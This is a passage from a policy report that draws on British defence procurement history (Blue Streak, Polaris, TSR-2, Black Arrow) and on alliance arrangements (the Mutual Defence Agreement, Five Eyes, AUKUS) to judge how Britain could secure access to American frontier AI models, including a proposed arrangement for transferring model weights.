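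On 13 April 1960 the defence minister, Harold Watkinson, told the Commons that Britain would stop developing Blue Streak as a weapon. It had cost £65 million and would cost between £500 million and £600 million to complete, according to Hansard (1960), the official record of Parliament. Watkinson insisted that he was not trying to save money. He said that missiles could now be fired from moving platforms, so one that needed a fixed site was no longer worth having.

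Watkinson hoped to replace it with Skybolt, a ballistic missile that the V-bombers could launch in flight. The United States was still developing Skybolt, and he said only that Washington would be "favourably disposed" to selling it. President Eisenhower had told Harold Macmillan, the prime minister, the same thing at Camp David a few weeks earlier. In return, though not as a formal condition, Macmillan had agreed to give American missile submarines a base in Scotland. The US Navy moved into Holy Loch, on the Clyde, in March 1961, while Skybolt was still being tested.

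George Brown, Labour's defence spokesman, welcomed the end of Blue Streak but pointed out that Skybolt did not yet exist and that nobody could know whether it ever would. Watkinson replied that the V-bombers would be good enough until after the mid-1960s, which left time to choose something else. The government kept calling its nuclear force "independent", a word that had become as loose in meaning as "sovereign" is in today's AI debate. In the Lords, one speaker mocked Watkinson for promising a contribution to "the independent Western deterrent" and then correcting himself to "an independent British contribution" (Hansard, 1960).

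Brown's doubts proved justified. In late 1962 the Kennedy administration cancelled Skybolt after rising costs and a series of failed tests. The US Air Force lost the missile too, but it was a bigger problem for Britain, which had planned no alternative to Skybolt, than for the Americans, who already had Minuteman missiles in silos and Polaris missiles in submarines.

### Nassau and the Polaris agreement

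Macmillan met President Kennedy at Nassau, in the Bahamas, from 18 to 21 December 1962. Hill describes the British delegation as close to panic. James Lighthill, who ran the government's aerospace research establishment, had written to Macmillan proposing a British missile based on Black Knight, a research rocket with an excellent flight record. He thought Britain could have 50 of the missiles for about £100 million, roughly what it still had to spend on Skybolt, and that the first could enter service in about four years. Hill thinks this would have been the best option if Britain had been on its own, although officials had badly underestimated the cost of earlier projects.

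Macmillan didn't need Lighthill's missile, because Kennedy agreed to sell him Polaris. Britain promised to assign its Polaris submarines to NATO, except when the British government decided that supreme national interests were at stake. Hill calls the deal "effectively without strings", which is a little generous, but the exception did leave the decision to fire with Britain.

Kennedy had several reasons to agree. Macmillan could argue that he had dropped Blue Streak and opened Holy Loch relying on an American promise, and Kennedy did not want to bring down a friendly government by breaking it. Britain already had a working bomber force and its own warheads, which it had improved with American help under a 1958 nuclear agreement. It was asking for one part of a weapon system and could build the rest. The threat to restart a British missile probably mattered less, since Lighthill's plan was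 only a note.

Under the UK government's *Polaris Sales Agreement* (1963), the United States supplied the missiles and the equipment to launch, aim and maintain them, while Britain built the submarines and warheads. Britain paid the same contract prices as the US Navy, plus 5 per cent towards American research and development done since the start of 1963. For missiles that would have cost the US Navy £100 million, Britain paid an extra £5 million, far less than the £500 million or more it would have cost to finish Blue Streak.

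The agreement also required each government to share later improvements with the other. Britain received technical documents that let it repair the equipment and, where necessary, make parts. It could not pass anything to a third country without American consent. The agreement contains no termination clause, but it sets no penalty if the United States fails to deliver.

The first British Polaris submarine went on patrol in 1968 and the last retired in 1996. By then the two governments had amended the agreement to cover Polaris's successor, Trident. The arrangement lasted partly because British missiles came off the same production lines as American ones, to the same standards. The United States could not scrap Polaris without disarming its own submarines, whereas it had other weapons to do Skybolt's job.

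### TSR-2 and the F-111

TSR-2 was a supersonic aircraft designed to fly low into enemy territory to bomb or photograph targets. Denis Healey, Labour's defence secretary, described its rising cost in Hansard's *Aircraft projects cancellation*. The Air Ministry had at first expected to spend less than £40 million on development. By October 1960 the estimate for the whole programme, including about 150 aircraft, was £330 million, and four years later it was £750 million. Its planned entry into service had slipped from 1965 to 1968. Healey asked the manufacturers for a fixed price, but they would cover no more than £11.5 million of any overrun.

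The government cancelled TSR-2 in April 1965 and took an option on American F-111s, up to 110 of them according to BAE Systems' *BAC TSR-2*. Healey expected to save at least £300 million even if he bought all of them. Christopher Soames, for the Conservatives, put the saving at £200 million and warned about paying in dollars. Two months earlier the government had cancelled a British fighter and a British transport aircraft in favour of American Phantoms and Hercules. Soames reckoned the three American purchases, with spares, would cost about £600 million in foreign currency. Healey replied that American credit would put off most of the F-111 payments until the 1970s.

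Healey negotiated more carefully over the F-111 than Britain had over Skybolt. The F-111 was already flying, and he had a maximum price in writing. According to Hansard (1965), he could wait until January 1966 to place a small first order and until April 1967 to order the rest. But the maximum price covered only the basic aircraft. In the 1967 debate in Hansard's *F111K aircraft contract*, an MP recalled a minister's assurance that "We might pay less, but we could not pay more", and questioned whether it still held. By then the planned purchase had shrunk to 50 aircraft, at about $6 million each, according to The Spectator's *Why?* (1967).

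Britain cancelled the order in January 1968, although the Americans had been willing to supply the aircraft. *BAC TSR 2*, an article on Fandom's military history wiki, attributes the cancellation to the F-111's rising cost and delays. Those mattered, but so did a financial crisis. In November 1967 the government had devalued the pound from $2.80 to $2.40, which raised the sterling price of dollar purchases by about 17 per cent. It was also withdrawing its forces from east of Suez, where it had mainly planned to use the F-111.

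The Royal Air Force made do with Buccaneers, British bombers designed for the navy. Healey had told MPs in 1965 that, 900 miles from base, it would take five Buccaneers to drop the same weight of bombs as one F-111. A real successor, the Tornado, which Britain built with West Germany and Italy, came into service only around 1980. British industry has not developed a front-line combat aircraft of that class alone since. Airforce Technology's *UK defence committee compares GCAP fighter with TSR failure* reports that Britain's current project, with Italy and Japan, has drawn comparisons with TSR-2 in Parliament.

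### Black Arrow

Black Arrow was much smaller and cheaper. It was a three-stage rocket, based on Black Knight, for launching small satellites. Hill puts its development cost at about £10 million. The Treasury opposed it from the start. In 1965 one official asked the Ministry of Aviation, "What satellites is the UK going to be putting up?", and the ministry never had a very good answer.

After a launch failed in September 1970, ministers asked William Penney, who had led the British atomic bomb project, to review the programme. He found that one launch a year was too few to prove the rocket was reliable, but more than Britain's few satellites needed. He recommended buying American rockets instead. Britain would give up "a certain political independence", he wrote, but he expected Washington to offer satisfactory safeguards. He also advised ministers to close the British programme only once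 they had acceptable terms from the Americans.

The government announced the cancellation of Black Arrow on 29 July 1971. It planned to launch the next satellite in 1974 on a Scout, a small American rocket it would buy from NASA, according to Hansard (1971). The last Black Arrow to fly was already on its way to the launch pad at Woomera in Australia. On 28 October it put Prospero, a 66-kilogram test satellite, into orbit, making Britain the sixth country to launch its own satellite. The remaining rocket went to a museum, and a Scout launched its intended satellite, Miranda, in 1974, according to the Science Museum Group's *Black Arrow R4*.

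Many accounts add that NASA had offered Britain free launches and withdrew the offer as soon as Britain had no rocket of its own. Hill writes that the offer "evaporated" but cites no document. *Black Arrow*, from the University of Alabama in Huntsville, describes instead a proposed exchange of launches between the Black Arrow and Scout rockets that fell through.

The evidence suggests the opposite. NASA launched British scientific satellites under a cooperative programme in which each country normally paid for its own part, so Britain did not pay for the rocket. That programme continued after Britain cancelled Black Arrow. NASA's *British Satellite to Be Launched* (1971) announced the next cooperative launch, on a Scout, less than a month after Prospero reached orbit. Miranda was different because it tested technology for British industry. Penney had recommended buying its launcher, and on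 the day they cancelled Black Arrow, ministers said they would do so, so they knew Britain would have to pay.

NASA did eventually charge Britain for launching a scientific satellite, UK-6, under an agreement it described in 1979 as "cost-reimbursable". But that was eight years after Black Arrow ended, and there is no sign that the end of Black Arrow caused the change. So the story often told as a warning about American promises is probably wrong.

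### Leaving the European launcher

Blue Streak later became the first stage of Europa, a satellite launcher built by the European Launcher Development Organisation. France and West Germany built the upper stages. Britain had proposed the project and at first paid nearly two-fifths of its cost, but the Labour government elected in 1964 wanted to leave without offending its partners. Hill argues that staying in half-heartedly cost nearly as much as leaving would have, and caused just as much resentment.

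In 1968 Britain said it would pay nothing beyond its existing commitments. Two years later, a minister told the Commons that nobody had ordered another Blue Streak that year, though the production facilities still existed (Hansard (1970)). Europa never put a satellite into orbit. The British first stage generally worked, but the upper stages kept failing, and the partners abandoned the rocket in 1973.

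France then led the development of a replacement, Ariane, with Britain as a very minor partner. France had a strong reason to persist, because when it and West Germany needed an American rocket to launch their Symphonie communications satellite, Washington had insisted that they not use the satellite commercially. Ariane first flew in 1979 and later became a leading launcher of commercial satellites. Britain's share of that business was small, although it had supplied the most reliable part of the earlier rocket.

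Britain lost the skills and facilities it needed to build rockets. In 1960 the Labour MP Desmond Donnelly warned that the Blue Streak teams were getting offers of better-paid work in America (Donnelly (1960), in *Space Research*). Half a century later, Hill found that all the engineers with relevant experience had retired and that the facilities had gone. A new British company, Orbex, hoped to launch from Scotland in 2022 but went bankrupt before its rocket had flown (Behind the Black, *Orbex failure occurred partly because UK government withheld promised funding*).

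| Programme | Cost | Substitute promised | What arrived | What Britain lost for good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Streak missile, cancelled 1960 | £65 million spent; £500–600 million to complete | Skybolt | Polaris, in service from 1968 | Long-range missiles of its own |
| TSR-2 aircraft, cancelled 1965 | £125 million spent; about £750 million in total | F-111 | Buccaneer, then the jointly built Tornado | Development of such aircraft without partners |
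| Black Arrow rocket, cancelled 1971 | About £10 million | Paid Scout launches | A Scout launch in 1974 | The rocket and the team that built it |
| Europa launcher, British withdrawal from 1968 | Nearly two-fifths of the cost at first | American rockets | American launches and a small part in Ariane | A leading role in European launchers |

### Would Britain have done better by carrying on?

Blue Streak would almost certainly have been a worse and more expensive weapon than Polaris, because a submarine is much harder to find than a silo. Macmillan's mistake was to give up the British missile before he had a firm contract for an American one that worked. He could have kept a small programme as insurance. In 1958 a British engine maker had sketched a lighter missile with fuel that could stay in its tanks for months, but Hill found no official reaction to it, even during the Skybolt crisis.

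The case for finishing TSR-2 is also weak. The Royal Air Force would have got its aircraft, but nobody would guarantee the price, and the government soon gave up most of the overseas commitments that had justified buying it. In 1965 Healey put the cost of TSR-2 and the two other cancelled aircraft at more than £1.2 billion from 1969 to 1972 alone. If Britain could not afford the F-111 in 1968, it could hardly have afforded an aircraft that cost twice as much.

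Rockets are harder to judge because their value depended on a market that hardly existed yet. Around 1959 the Post Office, which ran Britain's telephones, advised against communications satellites in high, fixed positions above the Earth, partly because callers would dislike the quarter-second delay. Such satellites later became the main business of commercial launchers. Hill thinks the technology Britain abandoned could have made money in the 1980s and 1990s, but he accepts that stopping was reasonable given what ministers wanted at the time. A state that leaves a field early gives up the chance of such later profits, and officials in 1971 had no good way to estimate what that chance was worth.

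Keeping the option open would have cost more than Black Arrow's budget suggests. Britain built a rocket only about every 18 months, but it had to keep the designers, the factory and the launch team together in between. A small national AI laboratory would have the same problem. If it trained a large model only once every few years, its best people would probably leave for companies that train them all the time.

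### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Polaris is an encouraging precedent because Britain got good terms even though it had already given up its own missile. The United States cancelled Skybolt, but it is unlikely to abandon frontier AI altogether, because American companies and government agencies depend on the same models that Britain would use. In June 2026, however, Washington cut off foreigners' access to working models. It never did that with Polaris, so the missile agreement does not show what Britain could do if it lost access to American AI.

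Britain would have had more time to react to losing American support for Polaris than to losing access to a frontier model. The United States could not switch off a missile once it was in a British submarine, and Britain had the documents to maintain it for a while. If a frontier model runs on its owner's computers, the owner can cut off access immediately. An AI agreement would be closer to Polaris if Britain received the model's weights and ran them in its own data centres.

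Even then, the weights would lose their value quickly. Britain used Polaris for 28 years, with one major upgrade, while a frontier model may be out of date within months. The clause on sharing improvements was a useful extra in 1963, but in an AI agreement it would be the main benefit. Britain would keep needing new models, and each delivery would give Washington another chance to delay or add conditions.

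The US government was also in a better position to promise missiles than it is to promise AI. It bought Polaris from contractors and could add British orders to its own. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google own their models, and a president who can stop them selling to Britain may not be able to make them sell. Washington would have to buy the rights, legislate or bring the companies into the agreement. The missile agreement had the same problem on a small scale. Where a contractor owned the rights to a design, the UK government often got only an American promise to use "best endeavors" to obtain them on fair terms.

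Britain also never promised not to build missiles, bombers or rockets. When Skybolt collapsed, Lighthill was free to propose a British missile and Macmillan was free to order one. A prime minister bound by a treaty not to train frontier models would not have that freedom.

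## Can intelligence and defence alliances guarantee access?

Britain's alliances with the United States give it secrets that almost no other country gets, but none obliges Washington to keep sharing. A similar agreement on AI could put American models on British government computers, where they would be harder to cut off than the models Britain lost in June 2026. It would probably cover only defence and intelligence work, so most British companies would still depend on ordinary commercial access.

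### How Britain lost America's nuclear secrets

In 1940 and 1941, scientists in Britain worked out that an atomic bomb was feasible, and their findings helped persuade the American government to start a large programme. The American project soon outgrew the British one. At Quebec in August 1943, Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt agreed to combine the two, and British scientists went to work at Los Alamos. In return, Churchill let the American president decide what share of the post-war industrial benefits Britain would get. The two leaders agreed in September 1944 that full collaboration would continue after the war unless both governments agreed to end it.

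Roosevelt died the following April. American officials could not find their copy of the 1944 agreement, which somebody had filed among naval papers, and Congress did not know about either deal. In August 1946 Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, known as the McMahon Act after its sponsor, Senator Brien McMahon. It barred American officials from sharing nuclear-weapons information with any other country. McMahon reportedly told Churchill years later that he would not have proposed the ban if he had known about the Quebec agreement. Roosevelt's secret promises therefore gave Britain little protection after his death, when Congress wanted a different policy.

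Britain decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb. A year later it gave up its veto over American use of the bomb and let the United States have two years of uranium from the Belgian Congo, in exchange for technical information that proved of limited help. In 1949 the two governments discussed a deal under which Britain would have given up most of its own bomb-making and received American bombs, much like the deal it might face over AI. The talks collapsed after February 1950, when British police arrested Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had passed secrets from Los Alamos to the Soviet Union.

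Britain tested an atomic bomb in October 1952 and its first fully successful hydrogen bomb in November 1957. In July 1958 the US Congress relaxed the McMahon Act, and Britain and the United States signed the Mutual Defence Agreement, which has governed their nuclear cooperation ever since.

### Did Britain's own bombs win back access?

A popular explanation is that Washington shared its secrets again because Britain had shown it could manage without them. The 1958 law supports this, since it let the United States share weapon designs only with an ally that had made "substantial progress" of its own. The congressional committee responsible explained that testing a few bombs would not be enough and that the ally needed its own laboratories and factories, a standard only Britain met.

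The dates give less support to the idea that Britain's own weapons won it American cooperation. Britain's atomic bomb of 1952 brought only limited cooperation over the next five years. President Eisenhower promised Harold Macmillan in late October 1957 that he would ask Congress to change the law, two weeks before Britain's successful hydrogen bomb test and three weeks after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, on a rocket that could also carry a warhead to America. Eisenhower also wanted to repair relations after the Suez crisis of 1956 and to base American missiles in eastern England. France tested a bomb in 1960 but got no comparable agreement.

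British capability was probably necessary, but the United States also had to want a stronger ally. Britain could hope for American attitudes to change in a similar way over AI, for example if China took the lead. But a state that had promised not to build frontier models would fail a test of "substantial progress" unless Congress accepted some other contribution instead.

The UK government's *Explanatory Memorandum on the Amendment to the Agreement* says that the Mutual Defence Agreement is compatible with the Non-Proliferation Treaty and does not transfer weapons or control over them. The United States can help Britain with warhead design only because Britain is in that treaty's upper tier. In an AI treaty Britain might be in the lower tier, and the text would then have to say explicitly that Britain could receive model weights.

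### What the nuclear agreement promises

The US-UK Mutual Defence Agreement covers atomic weapons, work to reduce nuclear threats and submarine reactors. The two countries exchange classified information, materials and equipment. According to the US Department of Energy's *The U.S.-U.K. Mutual Defense Agreement* (2024), the United States has no agreement as comprehensive with any other country.

Britain contributes research and an independent check on American work, and has also supplied materials. Between 1960 and 1979 it sent the United States about 5.4 tonnes of plutonium in exchange for highly enriched uranium and tritium. The UK government says the arrangement has greatly reduced the cost of its nuclear force.

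Even this agreement leaves each government free to refuse. Under the 1958 text, a government will share only if it decides that doing so helps its own defence and carries no unreasonable risk. The agreement has no overall end date, but under the original terms either side can stop the exchange of information by giving a year's notice before the end of a five-year period. *The Shifting Dynamics of UK-US Nuclear Weapons Cooperation* (2024) uses archive documents to argue that cooperation has fluctuated since 1958.

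Until 2024 the two governments had to renew the part of the agreement on materials and equipment every ten years. IPFM's *The United States and the United Kingdom amend the Mutual Defense Agreement* (2024) explains that an amendment signed that July removed the end date. In a Commons motion, UK Parliament's *Mutual Defence Agreement* (2024), 27 MPs objected that this ended regular review. But every renewal also gives the supplier a chance to ask more of a dependent state. An AI agreement with no expiry date would spare Britain those renewals, although Washington could still refuse to hand over the next model.

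### Why Five Eyes has survived its quarrels

Five Eyes is the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. It grew out of an agreement to share signals intelligence (intercepted communications) that Britain and the United States signed in March 1946, five months before the McMahon Act. Canada joined in 1948 and Australia and New Zealand in 1956, according to *Declassified UKUSA Signals Intelligence Agreement Documents Available* (2010) from the NSA, the American signals-intelligence agency.

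The 1946 agreement covers the whole process, from intercepting a message to breaking its code and translating it. The two countries share their work by default, and either can hold back a particular kind of work only with the other's consent. Both promised to keep such exceptions to a minimum. But either can end the agreement at any time by giving notice.

Britain mainly contributes the work of GCHQ, its signals intelligence agency, and useful locations. Its listening station in Hong Kong reportedly helped the Americans during the Vietnam War. Cyprus is close to the Middle East, and many transatlantic cables come ashore in Cornwall. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 showed that the NSA had paid GCHQ about £100 million over three years, so the Americans evidently thought GCHQ provided something they could not easily supply themselves.

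The best-known interruption came in August 1973. Henry Kissinger, the US national security adviser, was angry that Edward Heath, the British prime minister, insisted on consulting his European partners about transatlantic matters. Kissinger told US intelligence agencies to stop cooperating with Britain, according to Air Mail's review of Michael Smith's *The Real Special Relationship*. Heath had a chance to retaliate two months later, when war broke out in the Middle East and the Americans wanted to fly spy planes from bases in Britain and Cyprus. He imposed heavy restrictions, and the dispute over the flights lasted until the summer of 1974, according to the University of Warwick.

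Britain may not have lost much intelligence. Middle East Eye's *British diplomats probed Kissinger on possible use of force against Saudis* reports that the CIA and the NSA largely ignored Kissinger's order. *A Most Divisive Year*, a thesis based on British and American archives, concludes that the two countries' officials kept working together throughout. E-International Relations says that the flow of intelligence slowed for a while. It also relays a BBC journalist's claim that the Americans briefly cut off intelligence in late 1994 because they disliked British policy in Bosnia, but this secondhand claim is weak evidence for a secret event.

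Britain has withheld intelligence too. In autumn 2025, according to *UK suspends some intelligence sharing with US over boat strike concerns* (Bertrand, 2025), it stopped telling the US about suspected drug-smuggling boats in the Caribbean because it believed US strikes on them were illegal. British information had previously helped the US Coast Guard stop and search such boats. Other cooperation within the alliance continued.

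Five Eyes has lasted partly because the Americans would also lose information if they cut Britain off. Stopping the exchange is also hard, because thousands of people in several agencies share material every day and can be slow to obey an order they think foolish. Access to a frontier model is much easier to stop, as a single order to Anthropic showed in June 2026. Britain could respond by restricting American bases, as Heath did, but that would risk an intelligence alliance it probably needs more than Washington does.

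British officials already seem less confident about the alliance. Intelligence Online's *Blaise Metreweli, prospectrice éperdue d'alliances de renseignement face à l'instabilité américaine* (2026) reports that the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, has been looking for new partners to reduce the service's dependence on American data. Washington suspended intelligence-sharing with Ukraine during a diplomatic dispute in March 2025, and in October 2026 Euronews' *Could the US cut Ukraine off from vital military intelligence again?* (2026) discussed whether it would do so again. Ukraine has nothing like Britain's place in the alliance, but the suspension showed that Washington was willing to withhold intelligence to put pressure on a country at war.

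### What has AUKUS Pillar II delivered?

AUKUS is a defence pact that Australia, Britain and the United States announced in September 2021. Under Pillar I, Australia will get nuclear-powered submarines. Pillar II covers other advanced military technology, including AI, underwater drones and hypersonic missiles. Britain contributes test sites, companies, money and equipment such as Excalibur, a large underwater drone. Operators in Australia have controlled Excalibur in British waters.

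So far Pillar II has produced mostly trials. In July 2025 the partners put jointly developed AI on an Australian patrol aircraft for the first time. The software analysed data from floating listening devices called sonobuoys and was meant to find submarines faster than human operators could. In March 2026 the three countries tested drones and shared sensor data through a joint command hub on Salisbury Plain, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Capability achievements*.

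Defence ministers announced the first "signature project" in May 2026. The partners will make interchangeable sensors, weapons and other equipment for their underwater drones, with deliveries from 2027. John Healey, the British defence secretary, admitted that "for too long in AUKUS, we talked too much and delivered too little" (quoted in Mondaq's *AUKUS announces its first Pillar II signature project*). David Nockels, the Australian official in charge of Pillar II, disagrees with the critics and says much of the work is classified (Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS (Advanced Capabilities) Webinar* (2026)). He may be right, but outsiders can't check. *Making AUKUS Pillar 2 deliver* (2026), from the Australian think tank ASPI, warned in December that successful experiments do not by themselves get equipment to soldiers.

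Politics could also weaken the pact. The Pentagon spent several months reviewing AUKUS in 2025 before the three governments declared the pact "full steam ahead" in December. CSNS's *AUKUS Renewed* (2026) argues that the main danger for Britain is drift, as other demands compete for the defence budget.

### The licence exemption and its exclusions

The most useful result for companies is a change in American export law. An American company normally needs a licence to send military technology abroad. Since September 2024 it has not needed one for most transfers to approved users in Britain and Australia. The British or Australian government and the US government vet each foreign company that applies. Once a company is approved, its American suppliers only have to check that the item qualifies and stays within certain value limits.

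By December 2025 the scheme had over 700 approved users in the two countries, according to the US State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2025). Approved users can exchange classified items, but Britain still needs American permission to pass anything on to a fourth country. About 18 per cent of licence requests for Britain and Australia involved technology that the exemption does not cover. The department took an average of 16.6 days to decide those requests.

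The list of exclusions that the US State Department (2024) published with the original rule includes most missile technology covered by an international control regime, nuclear weapons, the F-22 fighter, know-how for designing crewed submarines, and classified equipment for electronic spying. The final rule of December 2025 left the list unchanged, according to Hogan Lovells' *US Department of State issues final rule implementing AUKUS exemptions*. Nockels said in mid-2026 that the exclusions were still a barrier and that Australia was lobbying Congress to ease the missile restrictions.

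None of the exclusions names AI, but that does not guarantee Britain access to frontier models. The State Department's exemption applies to military items, whereas the June 2026 ban came from the Commerce Department, which controls commercial technology with military uses. Commerce imposed the ban despite having made its own exemption for Britain and Australia in April 2024, which Sidley's *US State Department publishes DDTC rule* (2024) describes.

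If the State Department decided to treat a frontier model as a new kind of weapon, it might put the model in Category XXI, which covers military technology that fits nowhere else. The exemption excludes everything in that category unless the department specifically allows it, so Britain would have to ask for access to the newest technology.

### Designing a classified AI agreement

The three arrangements differ in how easily Washington can refuse.

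| Arrangement | What is shared | What Britain gives | Who can refuse | How it can end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual Defence Agreement | Nuclear information, materials and equipment | Research and, in the past, plutonium | Either government, for each transfer | By mutual consent; either side can stop information-sharing at set dates |
| Five Eyes signals agreement | Intercepts and code-breaking methods | GCHQ's work and well-placed sites | Either side, but exceptions need the other's consent | At any time, on notice |
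| AUKUS licence exemption | Most military technology, between approved users | Vetting of its companies; its own technology | Washington, by excluding a technology; the exporter, by not selling | By a change in American rules or law |

An AI agreement could combine Five Eyes' practice of sharing by default with the Mutual Defence Agreement's provision for transferring physical items. The United States would send the weights of each new frontier model to a secure British site for defence and intelligence use, unless it could show that the model met an agreed exception.

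The British site would not need to be large. A model with five trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would have five terabytes of weights. Each chip in Isambard-AI has 96 gigabytes of fast memory, so about 52 chips could hold one copy. Doubling that number to handle users' requests would take up 2 per cent of the machine. GCHQ or the Ministry of Defence could afford several such systems, disconnected from the internet.

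The small size is also a problem, because a spy could carry five terabytes out on a single disk. After Fuchs, Washington would want strict controls on copying and probably some say in who worked there. It might insist on keeping custody of the weights, as it does with the nuclear bombs it stores in Germany for German aircraft to drop in a war. American troops guard those bombs, and only the US president can release them. A server room on those terms would give Britain quick, private access to a model, but the United States could still refuse that access.

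Whoever holds the decryption keys decides how reliable the access is. If the system needs a new key from Washington every month, the United States can end access within a month. If the keys last for two years, Britain has that long to find a replacement. If training runs kept growing fivefold a year, Britain's model would by then have been trained with about a twenty-fifth of the compute of the newest ones, but that is still far better than losing all access without warning.

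The agreement could copy a rule from AUKUS for staff access. The June ban considered only nationality. Under the AUKUS rules, a British citizen who is also a national of another country can receive classified items without a separate licence if they work for an approved body and hold a security clearance equivalent to the American "Secret" level or higher. Clearance is a better test than nationality of whether someone can be trusted with a model, and thousands of people in Britain already have it.

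British and American testers could examine each new model together before it went into use. They could try it on classified data about real military networks, which a company's own testers may not be allowed to see. Britain would also have something to contribute, because a model may fail in a British system in ways that no American test would reveal. The agreement would need a deadline for these tests, or they could be used to delay British access indefinitely.

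Washington would want to limit how Britain used the models. It would probably forbid passing them to other countries, and might also forbid distillation, which means training one model to imitate another's answers. A ban on distillation would stop Britain from using an American model to improve its fallback model. If Britain supplied intelligence to train or test a shared system, it might in turn ask Washington not to use that system for strikes Britain considered illegal.

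### Why British companies would be left out

An agreement like this would help GCHQ find flaws in enemy networks, but a hospital or law firm could not use a model kept in a classified building. Earlier agreements deliberately separated military and commercial benefits. At Quebec, Churchill gave up any firm claim to industrial benefits to get British scientists into the bomb project. Under the 1946 signals agreement, each country needs the other's consent before giving shared intelligence to anyone who would exploit it commercially.

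AUKUS gives wider access because it includes companies, but only approved ones working on defence. Even if all 700 approved users were British, they would be fewer than one in 7,000 of Britain's businesses. The government could reasonably ask to add banks, power companies and others that need the best tools to defend their networks, and their security staff could get clearances. But most of the economic value of AI comes from ordinary businesses using it for everyday work, and vetting all of them would be impossible.

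A classified agreement could even leave these companies slightly worse off. During the June ban, ministers had strong reason to press for a quick return of access. If the armed forces and intelligence agencies had kept their models, the government would have felt less urgency, but the ban would have cost a software company just as much. Ministers would therefore need a separate agreement on commercial access, and should get it before they give up anything in return for the classified one.

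### Promising what a company owns

The McMahon Act gave the US government ownership of the country's bomb-making materials and the plants that produced them. When Washington promised in 1958 to share them with Britain, no private owner could object. Frontier models belong to their developers, so an AI agreement would need the consent of a company as well as two governments.

An export exemption doesn't solve this, because the company can still refuse to sell even if it doesn't need a licence. It might fear that someone would steal the weights, which are worth far more than any fee the British government would pay. It might also object to how Britain's armed forces would use the model. Anthropic refused to let its own government use its models for some military purposes, so it could refuse a foreign government too. A company can also be sold, or stop developing a model that the two governments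 were relying on.

The simplest solution would be for the Pentagon to buy the right to share a model with Britain whenever it buys the model for itself. The developer would know the terms in advance and could charge for them. For Britain, this would be better than asking each developer separately, because the Pentagon is a much bigger customer. But the contract would be between the Pentagon and the developer. If a later US administration gave up the right to share, or never used it, Britain could complain to Washington but would probably have no claim against the developer.

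## How far do trade and investment ties to the United States limit the choice?

Under a classified agreement, most British companies would still buy American AI on the open market, where access depends on trade relations as well as the alliance. Britain relies heavily on American cloud services, wants American investment and fears American tariffs. Under American pressure since 2025, it has mostly kept the laws Washington dislikes but hesitated to add new ones. This record suggests that ministers could fairly easily accept a junior role in an American-led AI order, but would find it much harder to join an agreement that Washington opposed.

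### What the Tech Prosperity Deal promised

The UK and US governments signed the Tech Prosperity Deal on 18 September 2025, during Donald Trump's state visit. It covers AI, nuclear energy and quantum computing. Under the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal*, the deal creates no legal obligations and commits neither side to spend anything. Either government can end it by written notice, which takes effect after 180 days if they cannot agree on a date.

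The deal also takes effect only "alongside substantive progress" on a wider trade agreement, the Economic Prosperity Deal. That condition gave Washington a reason to hold up AI cooperation during a dispute over food or taxes.

The British and American governments planned joint AI research in medicine, biotechnology and fusion, and planned to give scientists time on both countries' public computers. NASA and the UK Space Agency would develop AI models for space missions. The governments intended to promote exports of the "full stack of chips, data centers, and models". This would mostly help American companies, because Britain sells few of these things.

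BritishAmerican Business, a transatlantic business group, counts 27 commitments in the deal (*The US UK Technology Prosperity Deal*). But the law firm Hogan Lovells points out that the deal does not require either government to change any particular law or trade rule (*U.S./UK Tech Prosperity Deal*, 2025).

None of the AI commitments guarantees Britain access to a frontier model. The deal includes a partnership between AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to the White House's *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* (2025), the two institutes would exchange staff and good practice and improve their understanding of the most advanced models. When the White House asked companies a year later to keep new models from AISI, Britain could have complained that this violated the spirit of the deal, but not that it broke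 a promise.

### The suspension and the tariff threats

The United States suspended its tech deal with the United Kingdom in December 2025. Kirkwood (2026), in *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions*, blames disagreements over British restrictions on American farm products, online safety rules and digital taxes. Talks had restarted by February 2026, but in late October she described the revival as partial, with the disputes over tax and online safety unresolved. Some cooperation on subjects covered by the deal went ahead separately. In September the two governments were preparing to sign agreements on fusion research, AI and computing, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *UK and US fusion strike partnership to accelerate clean energy* (2026).

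Britain's digital services tax, introduced in 2020, takes 2 per cent of the revenue that search engines, social media companies and online marketplaces earn from British users. It applies only to companies with more than £500 million in worldwide revenue from these services, including more than £25 million from British users. Most of the companies that pay it are therefore large American ones, and the US government calls it discriminatory. The British government replies that these companies make money from British users but pay tax on their profits elsewhere.

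In April 2026, Trump threatened a "big tariff on the UK" over its digital tax (Lacey, 2026, *The UK tax that makes President Trump furious*). In June he threatened a 100 per cent tariff on any country with such a tax (Ingham, 2026, *Trump threatens 100% tariff on countries that tax US tech giants*). The UK tax raises roughly £800 million a year, while Britain exports about £60 billion of goods a year to the United States. If a 100 per cent tariff halved those exports, companies would lose about £30 billion a year in US sales, nearly 40 times what the tax raises, although they could sell some of the goods elsewhere.

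In August, Britain signalled that it might reconsider the tax after the administration warned that its threat was "not a bluff" (Ventura, 2026, *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat*). This was a smaller concession than it sounded, because Britain has always described the tax as temporary until there is an international agreement, and Kirkwood relays a report that Britain would replace it only once a "global solution" existed.

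The other main dispute is about the Online Safety Act 2023, which requires websites to act against illegal material and protect children. American critics say it censors American companies and their users. This dispute is closer to what an AI treaty would involve, because Britain would probably need a regulator that could give orders to American developers.

In *Auntie Beeb’s After Big Tech’s Billions. Uncle Sam’s After Revenge*, Sarkar (2026) reported on 4 December that Trump had again warned against targeting American technology companies. The warning came as the BBC was looking for new sources of revenue.

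### How much of the £31 billion has arrived?

Microsoft, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI, CoreWeave and others announced £31 billion of British investment alongside the deal, mostly in AI infrastructure. Microsoft pledged £22 billion of it, about half for running costs rather than new buildings and equipment. Some of this spending would probably have happened without the deal, since Microsoft has to serve its British customers.

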